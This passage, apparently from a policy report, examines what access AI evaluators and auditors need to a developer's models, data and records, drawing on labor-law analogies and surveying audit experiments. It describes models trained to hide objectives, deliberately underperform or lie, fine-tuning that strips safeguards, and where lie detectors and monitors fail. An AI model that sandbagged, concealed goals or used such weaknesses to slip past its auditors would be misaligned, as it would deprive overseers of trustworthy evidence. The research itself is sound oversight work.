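- For the labor-law test, the overseer is an evaluator with a legal right to the information it needs to check the claim. The tests behind the claim take the place of wage data, so the law presumes that information about them is relevant.
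- For the US test, it is an agency with authority to investigate false safety claims.
- For the EU test, it is the European Commission, checking whether the developer assessed the risk properly.

| Request | Labor-law test | US agency test | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internal test results | Presumed relevant | Passes | Passes |
| Failed or discarded test runs | Presumed relevant | Passes | Passes |
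| Raw chains of thought from the tests | Presumed relevant | Passes | Passes |
| Training-data filter | Needs a showing, unless the developer relies on it | Passes | Passes |
| Weights | Needs a showing | Doubtful | Needs a showing |
| Staff messages about the release decision | Needs a showing | Passes if the agency suspects deception, otherwise doubtful | Needs a link to one of the developer's duties |
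| Plans for the next model | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If a developer objects that a crashed test run shows nothing about the model, the overseer can't know whether that is true without looking. One run may have stopped because of a software fault and another because someone disliked the answers. The raw chains of thought are relevant because they may show that the model worked out a dangerous answer and then left it out of its response. Chains of thought from unrelated work, such as customers' programming sessions, would need a separate justification.

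The training-data filter removes dangerous biology from the material a model learns from. If the developer cites the filter to support its claim, it should have to show how the filter works, much as Truitt should have had to support its plea of poverty. If the developer relies only on its tests, the evaluator needs a fact that makes the filter relevant, such as the model giving a good answer to a question that the filter should have left it unable to answer. The Commission doesn't need such a fact, because the AI Act already requires developers to document how they filter training data.

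The weights are a harder case because of the word "cannot". An evaluator can learn whether the model will help by sending it questions, but a model that refuses may still be able to help. To find out, someone has to train the model not to refuse, which requires access to the weights. The developer could do this itself and let the evaluator question the altered model. The evaluator would then have to show why that was not enough, perhaps because the altered model still refused many questions.

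A US agency might also struggle to get a model's weights. One of the salt companies warned that if the FTC won, it could require car makers to include the cars themselves in their reports. Jackson answered that the limits on the FTC's power would stop it "considerably short" of that. Weights are more like the car than the report, although a power to inspect property may reach further than a power to demand reports.

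The claim is about the model, whereas staff messages about the release are mostly about what the company did with its findings. In 2020 the Board reviewed a union's requests to the electricity company Oncor item by item, in a case that later reached the Fifth Circuit. It upheld most of them but rejected a request for the company's reasons for assigning work to employees outside the union, because the union had not shown that those reasons were relevant. Evidence that a scientist at the developer had disputed the test results would probably be enough to make the messages relevant, much as the manager's phone call was enough in Montana.

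The plans for the next model are not relevant, for the same reason that Westinghouse's affirmative action plan was not. The D.C. Circuit said that challenging an employer's future plans is not normally a union's job, unless the employer's position in bargaining makes those plans relevant. The plans for the next model would become relevant if, for instance, the developer admitted a weakness in the current model but argued that the weakness didn't matter because a safer model would replace it within a month.

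These are answers about relevance only, and a developer might still refuse some of the relevant items on grounds of secrecy.

### Records nobody outside has heard of

All seven requests are for things that the overseer knows or can guess exist. The most important record may be one it has never heard of, such as a test that the developer ran once and never mentioned, having disliked the result. But if the overseer asks for "everything about biology", the developer can object that the demand is too vague. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Okla. Press Pub. Co. v. Walling*, a 1946 decision on which Jackson relied, recognized "too much indefiniteness or breadth" as a ground for resisting an agency's demand.

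Unions can request documents they can't name by describing how the employer used them. The USW guide suggests asking for all records that "refer to or reflect the factors" that led the employer to reject a grievance. An AI overseer could similarly ask for every record that staff consulted before concluding that the model could not help with a biological weapon, including those that suggested it could. The staff know which records they consulted, so the request is definite enough to answer even though the overseer doesn't.

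This would still miss a bad result that the staff had never consulted. An overseer could guard against that by first asking for a complete list of the tests on the model, taken from the computer system that ran them rather than from memory. It could then ask about any test missing from the developer's report.

Overseers can also learn from one another. The Montana union sent its questions after a national council of local unions warned that the company was using National Technicians elsewhere. The council also circulated a list of questions for its members to adapt. Evaluators who work with different AI developers could also exchange warnings and questions, but only if their contracts let them share what they learn.

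The Board's reasoning in G4S would hinder an evaluator's requests for a developer's records. The union there needed objective evidence before it asked for information, so it could not use a request to confirm a suspicion. An AI developer often holds the only facts that could turn an evaluator's suspicion into a reasonable belief, so the evaluator would need the records to justify asking for them. Legislators could avoid this problem by presuming that a complete list of a model's tests is relevant to any claim about what the model can do.

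### When the developer defines the task

Relevance depends on the task, so whoever defines the task largely decides what is relevant. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, limited the Hugging Face investigation to seven questions. A developer can also limit what counts as relevant by wording its claim narrowly. If it claims only that its model gives no meaningful help to people without scientific training, it can call its tests with trained biologists irrelevant.

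In two labor cases, courts rejected a version of this tactic, in which the employer used its own answer to the disputed question as a reason to withhold evidence. Acme had decided that it had not broken the contract, and CenturyTel had decided that its technicians were not doing the union's work. In *Morton Salt*, Jackson likewise asked whether the FTC had to rely on the companies' "honor" unless it happened to come across a violation.

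The European Commission could use the same reasoning. If a developer refused to hand over the logs of an accident during testing on the grounds that the accident fell outside the AI Act, the Commission could reply that it needs the logs to check whether that is true. The logs might show, for example, that the developer was already using the model to build its commercial products.

An employer that loses such a dispute also can't keep choosing which records to supply. In December 2025, an appeals court held Rieth-Riley Construction in contempt for still withholding some of the information the court had ordered it to give a union. The court fined the company $50,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case: Labor Relations/Refusal to Bargain* (2025).

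None of this helps an evaluator whose contract excludes a subject. In Acme's case, the Board noted that the union had not signed away its legal right to information. An evaluator such as METR has no such right, so an exclusion in its contract is final. Someone other than the developer would have to set the questions. For example, a statute or an industry standard could require any check of a biological-weapons claim to cover, among other things, whether the model helps people with scientific training and whether it still refuses after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

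### Fishing and staff time

Developers would reply that if requests can be open-ended, an evaluator with no particular concern could ask for every log that mentions biology in the hope of finding something embarrassing. Engineers, including some who would otherwise be working on safety, would have to spend time collecting and explaining those logs.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Union Sabotages Its Own Request For Information, Says NLRB* describes a union's request to the trucking company IronTiger Logistics for details of more than 10,000 work assignments. The company called the request harassment. The National Labor Relations Board dismissed the case because the union's representative had conceded, a day after sending the request, that all the information it sought was worthless, which few people who make such requests will admit.

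Jackson dismissed the complaint, calling "no fishing expeditions" a "colorful and nostalgic slogan". But he was defending an agency that Congress had created and courts could restrain. The objection is stronger against a private evaluator, and it seems fair to require the evaluator to explain each unusual request in return for a right to information.

Cost is a weaker reason to refuse. General Motors and Westinghouse complained about the time and money needed to supply their statistics. The D.C. Circuit accepted that this burden mattered in deciding how they should comply, but it did not excuse their refusal in this case. Federal rules already required them to keep most of the data, and they did not have to rearrange it to suit the union. Similarly, AI developers already have their test logs, though searching years of staff messages could be expensive.

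A developer that finds a request too broad should offer a narrower one. The salt companies never asked the FTC to narrow its order, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the order was excessive until they did. If they had asked, the FTC might have agreed to fewer records, or the companies would at least have had evidence of what compliance would cost.

The D.C. Circuit also worried that affirmative action plans, which often contained frank criticism of the employer's own record, would become less frank if employers knew that a union would read them. An AI developer's safety staff might likewise become more guarded if they expected outsiders to read their memos. One compromise would be to give overseers test data routinely and require them to show some reason to suspect a problem before reading the staff's own assessments. But under that rule, METR would have needed such a reason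 before it could read Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research.

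## Kinds of access to models, data and records

Even when its request is relevant, an overseer has to decide what to ask for. To check whether a model can help with a biological weapon, for example, the overseer could question the model, retrain it or read the developer's own test reports. These methods could lead to different answers.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors cannot do rigorous work if they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied on this black-box access, with at most some basic documentation. Google had taken a different view in 2021, telling the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

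The main argument is that a single harmful answer proves a model can give harmful answers, but no amount of testing can prove it never will, because the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. A black-box auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, and so may not know whether the model lacks an ability or a filter blocked the answer.

This is a stronger argument against relying on outputs than for any particular alternative. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are imperfect. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from openly available models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that outside evaluators had not yet tried full white-box access on a closed model.

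Later work has tried to specify the demand for deeper access more precisely. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) called for controlled access to model internals and to records of where training data came from. EU rules now let the European Commission ask for weights. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a draft of these rules in April 2026, partly because a precise list would reduce the risk of long legal battles over the Commission's powers.

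### From outputs to weights

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can discover, for example, that it writes working code for a cyberattack. But a developer that hosts the model may see the evaluator's questions and prepare its next model for them. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, keeps a separate set of test tasks private to protect its evaluations.

Raw chains of thought can reveal why a model did badly. A low chemistry score, for example, may mean that the model doesn't know the subject or that it recognized the test and deliberately underperformed. But a rival that obtained enough chains of thought could use them to train its own model. Evaluators also shouldn't treat them as a complete record, because a model's explanation of a decision often doesn't match how it reached that decision.

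Access to a model's output probabilities can greatly reduce the testing an evaluator needs to do. A model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. If it gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who sees only the outputs has about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of never seeing that answer in 1,000 attempts, and would need about 3,000 attempts to cut that chance to 5 percent. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer by multiplying those of its tokens, and a single query may be enough for a multiple-choice question. Long answers are harder because a model can word the same advice in many ways. An evaluator may also be able to use the probabilities to work out trade secrets, such as the model's size.

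Activations may contain information that a model has picked up but left out of its answers. Evaluators often look for it with a probe, a small program trained to detect one fact from the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to its users' politics. An evaluator could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but would never cover every topic. If probes could not tell from the activations which kind of user the model was talking to, that would be stronger evidence that it treats them alike. A successful probe would not show that it treats them differently, because a model may detect a user's politics without acting on them. Sharing activations carries a risk, because someone with enough of them may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

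White-box access also includes gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. Evaluators can use them to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, including gibberish strings that no human tester would think of. Evaluators who lack a closed model's gradients can sometimes find such an input on an openly available model and try it on the closed one. This has worked against GPT-4, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the closed model has no weaknesses of its own.

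Developers often have a version of a model that does not refuse requests, which they call "helpful-only". An evaluator can use it to measure what the model could do if an attacker got past its safeguards, but a dishonest evaluator could use it to carry out a cyberattack.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples. It can bring back abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed, and a few examples are often enough. The evaluator has to choose the examples carefully, because they might teach the model something it didn't know. If the examples leaked, they could show an attacker how to remove the safeguards.

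An evaluator with the weights can compare them with an earlier version and look for signs of tampering. But a leak of the weights would be irreversible, and overseers seldom need to take this risk. Of the techniques Casper and colleagues list, only copying the weights requires unrestricted access to them. For the others, evaluators can have their analyses run on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

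### Records and staff

An overseer with complete access to one model may still learn little about the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit can accurately assess a company's best-known product but miss an internal research model with far wider permissions. The company may also loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the audit. An overseer needs records and conversations with staff to find out about such models and changes.

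Training data can show where a model's fault came from. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Developers guard their data partly because rivals could copy how they select and clean it. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that appeared to have told evaluators more than basic facts about its training data, such as which topics it had excluded.

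Internal test results and methods let an evaluator check whether a reassuring score came from a model with its safeguards on. Full test transcripts may contain dangerous details about pathogens, so a company may offer a yes-or-no statement instead. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Such a statement does not show how good the internal tests were.

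Details of how safeguards are designed help evaluators find gaps without guessing, but they would also help a criminal. OpenAI and Anthropic have told CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, how their filters work, including known weaknesses.

Logs of computing use can reveal an undisclosed model. If a company's chips did more work than its declared training runs and products required, an auditor can ask what the rest was for. Other logs record what users and agents did, so they may contain customers' private messages.

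Incident records show whether a failure has happened before and how staff responded, but they may describe weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed yet. An auditor can learn from governance documents, such as release checklists and meeting notes, whether a company followed its own rules. These documents may also mention unannounced products.

Interviews can reveal that staff don't work the way the documents describe. But an evaluator who talks to engineers at several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of this than auditors do, because developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

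*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines auditors who work for a company and report to its board. It concludes that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards, while findings about who makes decisions last longest. An outside overseer would similarly need fresh access to each important model but could review governance less often.

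### Time to use the access

Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues propose more than 20 business days for the deepest evaluations.

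Longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model, in which case evaluators spend four weeks on a version that differs from the released version. A short second round of tests on the final version would reduce this problem.

More access can partly make up for less time. For example, evaluators who can see output probabilities need fewer samples. Extra documents help less, because someone with three days cannot read them all. AI agents can now do much of the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, but METR and Redwood still needed return visits to learn what was missing.

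### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels:

- AL1 gives evaluators black-box access to several versions of the model, including one without refusals. They can read chains of thought and switch filters off. They also learn the basics about training data and internal tests, and more about safeguards. They have at least 20 business days.
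- AL2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses, along with a detailed description of the developer's test methods.
- AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports. It allows more than 20 business days.

AL1 might suit a minor update, and AL2 a model significantly more capable than its predecessor. AL3 is for larger jumps in capability, particularly when the release decision depends on the results.

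The Code says that "appropriate" access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They admit that the Code is open to interpretation, and some of their inferences are easier to dispute than others. For example, the Code requires companies to give evaluators the least restricted versions of a model, with chains of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have the same access before release, since the security risks are similar. The inference is sensible, but a developer could reply that the Code doesn't explicitly require this access before release.

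Charnock and colleagues base AL2 largely on what developers have already offered, such as the output probabilities that OpenAI made available in 2023. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach", and developers would find it hard to call it impractical. But this also makes the standard depend on what developers have chosen to offer. AL1 is stricter than some of the practice it is supposed to reflect, because it requires four weeks of access and Anthropic allowed less than one.

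### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also published a scale in January 2026, but theirs ranks audits by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor checks samples but assumes the company isn't being deceptive. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit should hold up even against a company that tries hard to cheat, as in arms-control verification.

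| Level | Time and typical access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs, chains of thought, output scores, some documents and interviews | No evidence that the system can reliably assist new cyberattacks | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
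| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The company's test results are reproducible and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
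| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. Real arrangements don't always fit one level. Transluce's six-week pilot is about as long as an AAL-1 audit, but its staff can read training and test transcripts, which is closer to AAL-2 access.

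If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. They cite International Standard on Auditing 705 as a precedent, but that standard is more cautious and doesn't tell auditors to presume that missing evidence would be unfavorable.

### Minimum conditions, and how the schemes compare

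The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard of 2025 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation instead of levels. As Charnock and colleagues report, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends, where relevant, that evaluators receive:

- the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a model gets before a user's message;
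- information about training;
- the developer's own test results;
- known vulnerabilities.

If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. These conditions can fit almost any evaluation, but a developer and an evaluator could still disagree about what is sufficient.

All three schemes start from the question an evaluation has to answer and expect evaluators to receive some information from inside the company. They differ most in scope. A developer could provide AL3 access for one model and reveal little about the rest of its work, whereas an AAL-3 auditor can examine the whole company for years.

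Their vocabulary differs too. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box or de facto white-box access. Brundage and colleagues include raw output scores in AAL-1, which they otherwise describe as black-box. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute, so it should list each item of access it covers. RUSI (2026), a British defense and security think tank, has proposed harmonizing the terms and tiers in a Google-supported project.

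Experts also disagree about who should get the deepest access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), outside researchers typically have black-box access, trusted auditors grey-box access, and regulators grey- or white-box access. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compared audits in nine industries and recommended that public bodies carry out grey- and white-box tests themselves because the information is so sensitive. Private auditors could handle black-box tests and reviews of governance and security. Brundage and colleagues would trust private auditors with white-box access, provided that the companies they audit don't pay them. Public testing would require far more people than the AI Office's small evaluation unit has, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds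 of staff.

None of these schemes gives anyone a right to information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". The levels would become enforceable if a statute or contract adopted them. For example, an evaluator whose contract promised AL2 could insist on output probabilities. The Commission could also consult the levels when judging whether a signatory to the Code gave evaluators appropriate access.

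### What investigators need after an incident

Investigators of an incident have to find out what a particular system did and why, whereas evaluators before a release ask what a model could do. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant steers customers toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction. Someone may have corrupted the model's training data, planted a false document in the database it consults, or hidden instructions in a message. The firm has the logs, but only the developer has the model. A regulator may start with only the bad advice, from which it can identify a pattern but not the cause.

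Some evidence disappears quickly. The chip running the model may overwrite its activations before the next request. The exact text the model received, including any documents it looked up, is usually lost unless someone recorded it. Logs survive if the company keeps them, but the database changes with each edit. Weights and training data last longest, and normally only the developer has them.

A right to demand evidence may come too late unless the developer also has a duty to record and preserve it. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs only from systems it classes as high-risk, which leaves out many of a developer's internal tests.

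Investigators also have to know which version of the model was running. A developer may have updated it since the incident, so a later test could examine a different model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a time-stamped record of the exact model, settings and documents used for each action. Even the same version may not repeat the behavior, because its output is partly random. Investigators would have to run it many times and report how often the behavior recurred.

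In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood had transcripts but could not run the main model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would call this grey-box access, their term for access to logs and other records of a system in use, but not to the model's internals. They expect an outside regulator to begin with black-box access. The European Commission can demand much more if the AI Act covers the incident.

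### The least access for each question

An overseer can sometimes find a problem with very little access, but it usually needs more to conclude that there is no problem. The table therefore separates the access needed for each. Even the access in the last column can only support the conclusion that there is no problem, not prove it.

| Audit question | Least access that could reveal a problem | What a reassuring answer also needs |
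|---|---|---|
| Will the released product give dangerous help? | Outputs | Several weeks of testing, with chains of thought |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Outputs of a version without refusals | Fine-tuning |
| Does the model hold back during tests? | Raw chains of thought | Fine-tuning and activations |
| How often does a rare failure occur? | Outputs, with luck | Output probabilities or a very large number of samples |
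| Does a hidden trigger make the model misbehave? | Outputs, if the evaluator guesses the trigger | Activations, gradients and training data |
| Do the filters have gaps? | Outputs with the filters on | Filter designs and scores |
| Did the developer report its tests fairly? | Full internal results | A complete list of tests and a rerun of some of them |
| Did the company follow its own release rules? | Decision records | Interviews with staff |
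| Did the company train a model it has not disclosed? | Records of computing use | Continuous monitoring of its chips |
| Did a fault in the model cause an incident? | Logs and the exact text the model received | Weights, training data and proof of the model's version |

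## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

Researchers test how much deeper access helps auditors by building models with a known fault, giving auditors different amounts of access and counting how often they find the fault. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026. Access to the model's internals was decisive for some questions and added almost nothing for others.

### Comparing access with other resources

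Goyal and colleagues published the most systematic of these experiments in November 2026. They argue that auditors also need data and computing capacity, which the dispute over model access leaves out. An auditor with shallow access and thousands of queries might do as well as one with full access but very few queries.

The experiments simulate the auditor with a detector, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They vary how far into the model the detector can see, how many queries it can use and how many adjustable parameters it has, which represents computing capacity. They train and test the detector 64 times for each combination, then draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a line runs from shallow access with many queries to deep access with few, an auditor can exchange one resource for the other. If more of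 a resource never leads to a better line, it isn't worth negotiating for.

The lines are somewhat optimistic because they show the best of the 64 attempts, which a real auditor could not identify without knowing the answers. The measure of computing capacity is also narrow. For example, it leaves out the AI agents that METR needed to read the Hugging Face transcripts.

Goyal and colleagues score the detector in two ways. When it estimates a number, they use the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true value. If the true value is 0.10 for two models and the detector estimates 0.12 and 0.07, it misses by 0.02 and 0.03, and the mean absolute error is 0.025. When the detector has to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as lies and honest replies, they use AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest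 reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Unequal treatment of two groups

One test used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, as a lender might sort loan applicants. The detector had to estimate each classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. It could make between 4 and 100 queries per estimate, and its access ranged from predictions alone to all of the classifier's hidden layers, the calculation steps between input and output.

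More queries cut the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the detector was large enough to use them. A larger detector cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it without looking inside the model. The main obstacle is sampling error. With 50 yes-or-no answers for each group, the standard error of the gap can be as high as 0.10. With 5,000 for each group, it is at most 0.01. The classifiers had only five inputs each, but this reasoning doesn't depend on model size, so the result should carry over to large models if the auditor can ask enough questions and the developer returns the model's real answers.

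### Substituted answers

Another test allowed for the developer returning false answers. Suppose an auditor asks how a model would treat one loan applicant, and the developer returns the model's answer for someone else. Goyal and colleagues chose the other applicant so that the model gave the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They used 1,500 small classifiers to test whether the detector could identify the genuine answers.

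When the detector saw only predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. To someone who doesn't already know the model, "yes" is as plausible as "no". Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably still holds details of the applicant the model was actually assessing, and the detector can detect that they don't match the applicant in the query.

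These gains bring the average to about 0.7, which is far from reliable. The test also assumes that a developer who fakes an answer will pass on the genuine activations behind it. Faking the activations too would be harder, but an auditor would need a more sophisticated detector and many samples to notice. Investigators have already encountered falsified records in the Hugging Face transcripts.

Customers of language models face a related problem when a provider sells access to one model and quietly answers some requests with a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed version of it. The programs were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Output probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but an auditor needs a copy of the genuine model to compare them against.

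*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, had more success with text alone. Its test calculates how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the replies that are too surprising. When another model wrote a tenth of the replies, the test needed only 200 requests to detect the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, though in one setting it never did.

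This apparent success for black-box auditing depends on access to the advertised model's weights, which the auditor needs to calculate the surprise. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but only the developer has a closed model's, so an outside auditor could not run the test on a closed model.

### Lies

Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives its average AUROC.

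| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, and the best results required both internals and many transcripts. Almost all the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035. If this holds more widely, a developer could give auditors most of what they need for this task by sharing one layer's activations, without exposing the weights.

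A false reply can read the same whether the model is lying or mistaken. But the model's activations while it writes the reply can reflect both the instruction to deceive and the answer it would otherwise have given. The wording also reveals some of this, and more transcripts help a detector find it. How much the wording reveals depends on the model. From text alone, the detector scored 0.78 on a model from Mistral and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. On the Mistral model, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers, so an access rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

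The detector did much worse on kinds of lie it was not trained on, such as a model denying knowledge after a user had stated a harmful purpose, or deliberately choosing a wrong answer under similar pressure. With full access and all the transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the deliberately wrong answers, it was close to chance for two models. Training on more transcripts made these scores slightly worse on average.

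This is probably because the detector had partly learned to recognize traces of the instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies without one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which detectors trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions often mistake fiction and role-play for deception. Overseers mostly worry about lies that nobody told the model to tell, so this reliance on traces of an instruction is the most serious weakness in the evidence for lie detectors.

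Training detectors on more varied examples may help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, then tested them on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one was lying. The test transcripts had the same structure, with the chain of thought removed, so a reader could not tell from the denials which model was lying. A detector that used the models' activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

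An earlier team had tried detectors in the same setting and found them ineffective, so this is progress. But at an error rate of 3 percent, false flags would still overwhelm an auditor who checked ordinary conversations. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, 100,000 replies would produce 94 correct flags and about 3,000 false ones. An auditor could use the detector to decide where to look, but could not base a finding on it alone.

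### Human auditors and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game played by human teams. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting the graders' flaws, and then trained it to conceal this objective. On the surface, the model only had odd habits, such as recommending bottled water too often. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective had up to three days to find out what was wrong.

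*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

The result is weaker evidence for deeper access than it seems. The failed team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game cannot show which of them mattered. It was also a single team, which may have been less skillful or less lucky. The researchers could not repeat the game with the same people, who by then knew the answer.

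Anthropic avoided this problem by replacing the people with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone found the objective 13 percent of the time, and a system that combined many agents' findings found it 42 percent of the time. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, which may have raised their scores. Still, the finding suggests that a right to inspect only the model would have left out the training data, one of the two kinds of access the winning teams used.

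A later game at the UK's AI Security Institute was harder. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. After 160 hours of work, with access to the models' internals but no permission to train them, the team classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged the three normal ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 right on average.

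Deeper access helped the auditors a little without making them reliable. But the other side had trained its models specifically to fool them, and accidental faults may be easier to find.

In the same game, training each of the two underperforming models on a single correct example from a test restored its full ability on that test. The training also improved some of the other models, so it could not reliably identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. An overseer who only needs to know what a model can do can still train it this way and measure the result.

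### When prompts beat internals

Auditing games with one or a few teams can't support general conclusions, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model repeatedly with different tools. It identified the behavior 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 percent of the time with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the examined model to continue.

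Tools that read or altered the models' internals did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse. Sometimes the investigator failed to use the evidence a tool gave it. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

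*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to uncover a fact that models had been trained to conceal, such as the user's gender. Black-box techniques worked best in every setting, while techniques that read the models' internals helped less.

Both studies use "black-box" broadly, though. Their most effective techniques include writing the first words of the model's reply and having the model write the user's side of a conversation. A developer's public product may not allow either technique, but the developer could allow both for an evaluator without revealing any internals, so an evaluator should request them explicitly. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of models with corrupted training data, uses the term even more broadly. It found that access to internal states did not improve its audit, but its "black-box" auditor could see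 output probabilities from both the suspect model and the original version.

Direct comparisons of lie detectors are less favorable to black-box methods. Parrack and colleagues measured how much a monitor improves when it can use a model's activations as well as its text. Goyal and colleagues describe the result as a weak advantage for white-box detectors, and Hollinsworth and colleagues call the wider evidence mixed.

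The results conflict less than they seem to. If a model flatters everyone, the flattery appears in its ordinary replies, and an auditor can usually find it by trying enough varied prompts. In Hollinsworth's test, the text of the denials didn't show which were honest, so an auditor who could see only that text would have learned nothing by reading more of it.

### Can more queries replace internals?

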